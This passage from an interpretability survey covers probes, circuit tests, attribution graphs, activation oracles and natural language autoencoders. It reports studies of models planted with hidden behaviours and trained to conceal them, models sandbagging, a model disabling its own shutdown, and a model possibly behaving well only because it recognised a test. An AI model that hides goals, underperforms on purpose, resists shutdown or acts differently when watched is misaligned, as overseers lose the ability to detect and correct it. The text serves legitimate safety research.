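- **A mismatch between measure and claim:** researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for instance when they report a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes something.

Probing results from a BERT with random weights reflect both estimation error and a mismatch between what the probe's accuracy measures and what BERT computes. More data would reduce the estimation error but would not fix the mismatch.

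### Stating what an explanation has to explain

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers should treat an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network. They define an interpretability task by three choices: which questions to ask and how often (μ), which kinds of explanation to allow (*E*), and how to score a wrong answer (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is then its average score over the questions:

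*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as relabelling.

The paper's example is a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. The possible explanations are circuits that keep some of the units and fix the others at 0. If both inputs are equally common, the share of wrong answers is as follows:

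| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither unit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits predict the network's output perfectly on ordinary inputs, so those inputs can't show which circuit is correct. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, and both are wrong because each omits a unit that can turn the output on by itself. Only the larger circuit also predicts what happens when somebody forces a unit to 1. These interventions identify the correct circuit here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would do so.

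Probes, circuits and causal abstraction all fit this scheme. Interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, is 1 minus the error when each question is a swap between inputs and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. A researcher can still choose questions that favour her explanation, but she must state which questions she chose so that readers can judge them.

### A *p*-value from twenty random networks

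To guard against findings like the one in the random BERT, the paper recommends running the same analysis on several networks with the same design but random weights. The procedure for a probe would be:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Give a copy of the network random weights, train a new probe on it, and record that accuracy too.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *B* random networks.
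4. Count the random networks that did at least as well as the real one, and call this number *k*.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

Suppose the probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and the best of 20 random networks reaches 74%. No random network matches the trained one, so *k* is 0 and *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 21, so it would come first one time in 21. If one random network also reached 80%, *p* would be 2/21, or 0.095, and the result would no longer count as significant. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

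As with the salmon, this test needs a correction when it is run many times. A researcher who tests each of BERT's 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a *p*-value of 0.05/12 or less, which takes at least 239 random networks. That is feasible for small models. For large ones, the paper suggests comparisons that take less computation, such as randomising only one block of layers or shuffling the labels.

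The researchers tried the test on three kinds of published probing results, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer, though their advantage grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the numbers for each word and the comparison measures what BERT's computation adds.

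The third result held up better. Other researchers had found that a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and had suggested that the model contains something like a map. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the numbers representing the place names before any layer processed them already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers preserved and slightly improved it. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers add some geographic information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

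### Is statistics the right remedy?

Some people think each failure calls for a better method, not a general theory. The paper responds that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers invented one case at a time. Others believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the job is to find it, but they too need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest algorithm can help, though it fails in the example with units A and B.

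Other researchers would treat explanations as descriptive statistics and leave causes out. That works for questions about what usually happens in a network, but it can't support the claim that a component carries out a certain step. Engineers may prefer to judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper treats this view sympathetically but points out that a measure of usefulness can also produce false findings if nobody compares it with a baseline. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what users understand.

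The replies are mostly persuasive, but the random-network test is easy to pass, as the paper acknowledges. It would probably not have caught the false carry that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Llama. A network with random weights can't add 27 and 64, so such a network would have failed the test that the false carry passed. Random networks expose findings that don't depend on learning, but they are little help when researchers misunderstand how a trained network does what it has learned.

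Lan and colleagues include comparisons with random models and scrambled labels in their draft list of checks for auditing interpretability studies. They also warn that a study can pass every check on such a list and still be wrong.

### Circuits on trial

A random network is one possible baseline, but a claim about a circuit can also face competition from other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests:

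- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round. Shi and colleagues allowed a departure of 10 percentage points from 50%.
- **Independence:** once the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit should be superfluous. To see what a superfluous connection looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how little it mattered when they removed a piece of one.

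The tests covered four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One was the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small. Another lets the same model complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two came from very small models. One copies repeated text, and the other fills in documentation for computer code.

They also needed circuits whose workings nobody disputes, so they used Tracr, a tool that translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, the correct circuit is known from the start. They used two programs, one that reversed a sequence and one that calculated what proportion of a sequence's symbols were "x".

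| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| both Tracr programs | passed | passed | passed |
| copying repeated text | failed | passed | passed |
| code documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| "Mary" | failed | failed | failed |
| later year | failed | failed | failed |

The compiled programs passed every test, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. The two circuits from GPT-2 failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the "Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

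In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared these circuits with random circuits of various sizes. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random ones were nine-tenths the size of the whole model. So the circuits capture something important about how GPT-2 does the task, but they are not a complete and minimal account of it.

In two of the strict tests, equivalence and independence, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes when the data show no significant discrepancy, but a real discrepancy can go unnoticed if there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also found a reason for caution about experiments that remove a circuit to see how much damage this does. When they used activations from altered prompts as replacements, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more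 damage than replacing every connection in the model. This did not happen when they used zeros.

Tracr's networks are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, is meant to be more realistic. Its networks were trained towards a known circuit, which makes their weights more like those of an ordinary model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, compares methods on shared tasks, mostly in ordinary language models. Distributed alignment search did best there at locating the variables of an algorithm, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Since nobody knows the full mechanism in most of those models, the benchmark largely scores methods with the same intervention tests that more than one explanation can pass.

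### Models with a planted secret

People who worry about dangerous AI mainly want to know whether inspection would reveal something a model is hiding. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. But participants can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer, so it is a poor way to compare many tools.

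In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model quietly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases.

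The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI with that behaviour. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to disclose it. For half of the models they used only examples of good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and for the other half they also penalised disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure produced 56 models.

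The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied prompts:

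- In the most successful, the suspect model continued a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format (58.0%).
- In another, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%).
- In the third, the tool supplied the first words of the model's answer and let it carry on (51.6%).

Without the helper, the same tricks worked no better than ordinary chat. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many prompts, which the investigator rarely did on its own.

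Five other tools used the model's activations. Two relied on sparse autoencoders and on a lens that turns activations into words. A third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. The remaining two pushed the activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest or more willing to confess. On average, their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model:

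| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| documents | good answers only | +6.7 points |
| chats | good answers only | about 0 |
| documents | confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| chats | confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

In this experiment, access to a model's internals worked no better than questioning the model, and in half of the settings it made the investigator slightly worse. Pushing the model towards honesty was particularly harmful, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. This method often produced false reports of faults, and the investigator wasted time on them.

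Inspection tools did succeed in individual cases. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing particular laws. For the version that had learned this from documents and was trained only on good answers, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, because they showed features for regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator followed up with questions. The activation oracle reached 14, but two of the questioning tools reached 15.

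An investigator can fail even when the internal tools find something useful. In the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the format of inputs and outputs in competitive programming, which is a good clue. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and expect that more capable agents may narrow it. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was not the strongest model available at the time, so a better one might get more out of the same clues.

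In another contest that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, some models deliberately performed below their ability, and auditors who could only question the models could not tell which ones were doing so.

### Are planted mechanisms like learned ones?

A test with a known answer is only useful if the method would behave similarly where the answer is unknown. Chaszczewicz notes that good results for saliency maps on artificial images don't necessarily carry over to real ones. The same doubt applies to the circuit tests because the circuits from GPT-2, unlike the compiled programs, had unclear boundaries and superfluous parts. A method may work well on Tracr's networks without ever being tested on backup heads or neurons that several tasks share. Failure on Tracr's networks is more informative, since a method that can't find a mechanism there is unlikely to find it in a language model.

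Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations, and that comparing the activations before and after training can reveal the subject. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely, and there may be no earlier copy of the model without it for comparison. If so, the internal tools in AuditBench had an advantage they would lack in practice, which makes their weak results more worrying.

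But the questioning tools had an advantage too. The best of them asked the model to continue raw text, and it found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. Those models had trained on thousands of texts describing the behaviour, so they were prone to write another. A model that had learned the behaviour through rewards would have no such texts to reproduce. On the hardest models, which had learned from chats and been penalised in training for confessing, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate on those models was 22%, compared with 51% on the easiest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that conceals its behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on all of them.

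The scoring may also penalise correct findings. Llama 3.3 70B already had faults before anyone planted a new one, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. If an investigator had reported one of these faults, the benchmark would have counted it as a wrong answer, even though the problem was real and naturally learned.

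## How much of a language model's computation can be traced or put into words?

A researcher who trains a probe or patches an activation usually starts with a guess, for instance that a certain layer holds the name of a country. Two newer kinds of method rely less on an initial guess. Attribution graphs map the steps that led a model to a particular output, and text-based methods translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences.

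### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The many neurons in each MLP make it hard to work out how much an early feature contributed to a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by tracing the influence through a stand-in with simpler parts:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the outputs of all the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a long list of features, few of which are active at once.
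2. They put the transcoder in the place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier position, from the original model and keep them fixed.
4. They calculate how much each input word, active feature and error term adds to each later feature and to the score of the output word.
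5. They prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
6. They group features that play a similar role, mostly by hand.
7. They suppress or amplify a group in the original model and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

At layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

*a*<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>ℓ</sub>*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*≤ℓ</sub> *D*<sub>*k*→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub>

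where *x* is the residual stream, *a* holds the activations of the features, and *ŷ* is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold by zero. The sum means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, and on average 235 of them were active on each token.

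Without error terms, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two for an 18-layer research model, using words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicted the same word in 50% of cases.

Each error term is the difference between what an MLP adds to the residual stream on a given prompt and what the transcoder adds in its place. If the MLP adds (3, 4) and the transcoder adds (2.5, 4.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). Including all the error terms guarantees that the stand-in gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

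The values on the arrows into a feature in the graph simply add up. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from error terms, for a total of 6. According to the graph, the feature would receive only 3 without the Texas features. Nobody can interpret the 1 from the error terms, which have no arrows leading into them.

Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so the researchers group the nodes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and also a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".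 To check the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and switched on features for California. The model answered "Sacramento".

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly, and its graph contains several paths that work in parallel. Two of them are easy to follow:

| Path | What it takes from the prompt | What it contributes |
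|---|---|---|
| rough size | a number near 36 and a number near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| last digit | a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path relies on a "lookup-table" feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model has in effect memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

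Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of features to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The final 8 would fit the model having added 9 to 9, but suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are partly separate, but it gives weaker support to any exact account of what each path computes.

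The lookup-table feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

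Then they asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, and no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues think the two differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by whatever means produced correct sums. The graph can't rule out a carrying step, since error terms could hide one, but it does show that mechanisms Claude didn't mention contribute to the answer.

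People's accounts of their own reasons can go wrong in a similar way. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory about what causes such choices, without having observed the actual cause. Claude's answer fits that description, since most people would expect it to carry the 1. But one sum doesn't show how often a model's explanations are wrong, and Claude may have more insight into how it does other tasks.

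### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attention is one of the biggest gaps. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model found that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Claude picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

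Explaining attention requires looking at pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every two positions, and several attention heads may jointly produce the effect.

For some prompts, the attribution graph consists mostly of error terms, which stand for computation that the identified features don't capture. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal back to the words because almost everything active on those words was an error term. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive, and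 they have to think of adding them to the graph.

Features can also be narrower than the idea a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Researchers can also mislabel features. When the team checked addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that several labels they had based on ordinary text examples were wrong. For example, they had labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers have no such complete check for features like one about refusing requests.

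Even a readable graph can describe the stand-in model better than the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a stand-in with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter, but if the original model uses the chain, the graph is wrong about how that model works.

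Interventions can catch only some of these mistakes. When researchers suppress a feature, the experiment's design makes the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly almost certain to appear. Effects further along the path, especially on the output, are a real test. In the published cases, these later effects mostly matched the predictions, though researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention worked best.

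Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers applied the same disturbance to the research model and its stand-in, the two responses were similar one layer later and drifted apart over further layers. So the graphs describe short stretches of a computation more accurately than long ones.

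Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report. Work from 2026 has also reduced some of its problems. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features gave clearly better graphs than neurons. But Arora and colleagues traced equally sparse neuron circuits, which don't require imitating the MLPs and so avoid the resulting error terms. Anthropic researchers also built a graph for Claude Opus 4.6 that showed the model drawing more strongly on one earlier number than on another, though it does not show why the attention heads attended as they did.

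### Asking questions about an activation

A graph takes time and training to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists this as a drawback of both graphs and sparse autoencoders, whose outputs are still complicated. If a language model could read activations, researchers could simply ask it what those activations contain.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some further training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation *v* from the original model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

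*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

This rescales *v* to the length of *h*. If *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *h* has length 10, the oracle receives an extra (6, 8). It learned from about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about the instructions a model was following, such as what tone it should use
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
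- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

The researchers know the right answer, so they can train the oracle to make that answer more probable. To test it, they used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The oracle did at least as well as the best method of questioning the model on two of the three kinds of secret.

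A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found in the activation a fact the model was using. Activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and work out the answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, if the text says that a man has just lost his job, an oracle that reconstructs it can guess that he is sad, as any competent reader would.

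Karvonen and colleagues therefore tried questions whose answers weren't in the text. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as a person's favourite food, and collected activations from a prompt that gave only the name. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models. On open-weight models, it answered about 14% of open questions correctly, against about 5% for a copy without the special training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The scores are low, but the facts can't have come from the prompt. The scores may also understate what an oracle can do, since nobody knows how much of this knowledge the activations held, and probes in a related experiment reached only 25%.

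The oracles often give wrong answers, and their training didn't teach them to express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make them more reliable, mainly with better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

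Repeating a question also helps identify reliable answers. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items had such an answer. Out of 1,000 items, this would give about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with about 466 correct and 534 wrong from accepting every single answer.

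The scoring method can also understate what an oracle can detect. On a test for flattery, one oracle almost always answered "no" and got 50% right, no better than chance. But in 83% of pairs of one flattering and one non-flattering case, it gave "yes" a higher score for the flattering one. Bauer and colleagues conclude that oracles are useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. They add that oracles still frequently invent details, and that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight.

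### From activation to text and back

The trouble with training on questions is that researchers need to know the answers. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the training needs no correct description of what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *z* of a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The pair is scored by how much of the variation it recovers:

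score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation and *h̄* is the average of all activations. Guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the squared error is 3 for the reconstruction and 10 for the average, the score is 0.7.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, scores were 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that led to a good reconstruction, while continuing to train the reconstructor. The finished NLAs scored 0.6–0.8.

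The score can be high even if the text is false. The two models could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning. The verbaliser sometimes quotes the original text, but it can't copy long prompts in full because its output has fewer than 500 tokens.

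Invented details are a more serious problem. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout the reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved. Presumably naming the wrong chronicle still helps the reconstructor if it comes from the right dynasty.

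Deleting a true claim from the text usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These checks also cover only claims about the prompt, which researchers can compare with the prompt itself. Researchers can't check claims about what the model was planning or suspected this way.

### Is the text a reading or a guess?

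Researchers can test a claim about a model's plan by changing the plan and seeing what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break between them already mentioned a rabbit, and Lindsey and colleagues had found rabbit features at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

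A second experiment avoids the objection that adding "mouse" to an activation may just make a model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers asked for an odd number but included a hidden instruction that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't tell it to choose them. Random changes to the activation had a smaller effect. This is better evidence that the text described something the model used, though the behaviour was fragile and didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.

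Safety researchers especially want to know whether a model suspects a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of many responses and counted a response as aware if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, all from two conversations about designing evaluations. Checking 50 tokens per response inflates these figures. If the NLA's text wrongly referred to a test for one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware.

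They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case. This result and the comparison with coding sessions share a weakness, because a verbaliser would produce the same pattern if it reconstructed the prompt and made its own classification of whether the prompt looked like a test.

In a third experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. The NLA's mentions of tests rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations, which is harder to explain as a guess from the prompt. However, the push also changed the activations that the verbaliser read, so the experiment shows that an NLA can detect such a signal, but not how often the signal amounts to a suspicion in normal use. The measure also misses some suspicions, since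 on one evaluation the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA indicated.

A verbaliser might also draw on its own knowledge. The researchers gave an AI investigator an NLA for a model with a planted motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The investigator could identify the motive without access to the model's training data, which sparse autoencoders hadn't reliably made possible. But the NLA had started as a copy of that model, so its own weights contained the planted knowledge. The result shows that NLAs are useful for such investigations, but not how much of the text came from the activation.

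NLAs have an advantage over oracles because they describe an activation without a question, such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?", that suggests an answer. Neither method shows which part of an activation led to a statement, or how the model computed what the activation contains. NLAs also take a lot of compute because they generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so researchers can't practically run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

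### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that can yield results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to give. Google DeepMind's team had turned to more practical goals a year earlier, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

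According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is going better, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that flags conversations for further checks can be useful even if some of its output is false, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that a model is safe.

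## What has inspection shown about why particular models misbehaved?

In a talk about his team's work, Nanda gave the hypothetical example of a company that finds its AI model has put a serious security flaw into the code that monitors other AI systems. The model may have been trying to weaken the monitoring, or it may have been confused. Nanda argued that nobody will respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

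Investigators of a real incident start with some bad behaviour and several explanations that fit it. Unlike auditors looking for a planted trait, they can't check their conclusion with someone who knows the answer. They can study the model's activations, read the reasoning it wrote before acting, or change its instructions and run it again. The written reasoning also needs checking, because a model can misdescribe its own process, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1.

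### A model that blocked its own shutdown

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers examined a model that appeared to resist being shut down. It had a series of tasks to complete, learned that its computer would shut down before it finished, and sometimes disabled the shutdown. One explanation was self-preservation. The other was that the model had conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and took the first to be more important.

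The model's written reasoning was mostly about finishing the tasks. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Such a clarification should work on a model that was merely confused, but not on one determined to keep running. The researchers could therefore test the two explanations by changing about a sentence of the prompt, without examining any activations.

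This result removes the reason for thinking that the behaviour showed self-preservation, and a probe would probably have added little. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that gives way to a clear order, and it isn't evidence of what a different model would do.

### Good behaviour from a model that recognised the test

Changing the prompt is less useful when the model may be reacting to being tested. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By Nanda's account, Sonnet scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended. It was also much better than earlier models at noticing tests, so it might have been well behaved in general, or it might have behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

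Researchers can try to make the tests more realistic, but a model that is good at spotting tests may spot those as well. Telling it that the situation is real doesn't help much either, since a tester might write exactly that. Anthropic's researchers changed the activations instead. They took a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference between the model's activations on the two:

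*v* = *h*<sub>test</sub> − *h*<sub>user</sub>

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is an activation during the evaluation and α is the strength of the edit. If the two prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0), and an edit of strength 1 turns (4, 5) into (2, 5). Nanda reports that this seemed to stop Sonnet from thinking it was in an evaluation, so the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour. He was struck by how simple the method was, as it required no circuit or list of features. He contrasted it with years of attempts at near-complete understanding that he thinks produced almost nothing useful.

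His talk gives no figure for how much the edited model misbehaved. Any such figure would need to be compared with the effect of random edits of the same size, a check that Zahedi and colleagues ran when they swapped countries. Suppose that Sonnet misbehaves in none of 100 runs normally and in 8 of 100 with the edit. Its recognition of the test may have been holding the bad behaviour back. But if random edits produce bad behaviour in 6 of 100 runs, the 8 are weak evidence for that. If random edits produce none, the direction itself matters.

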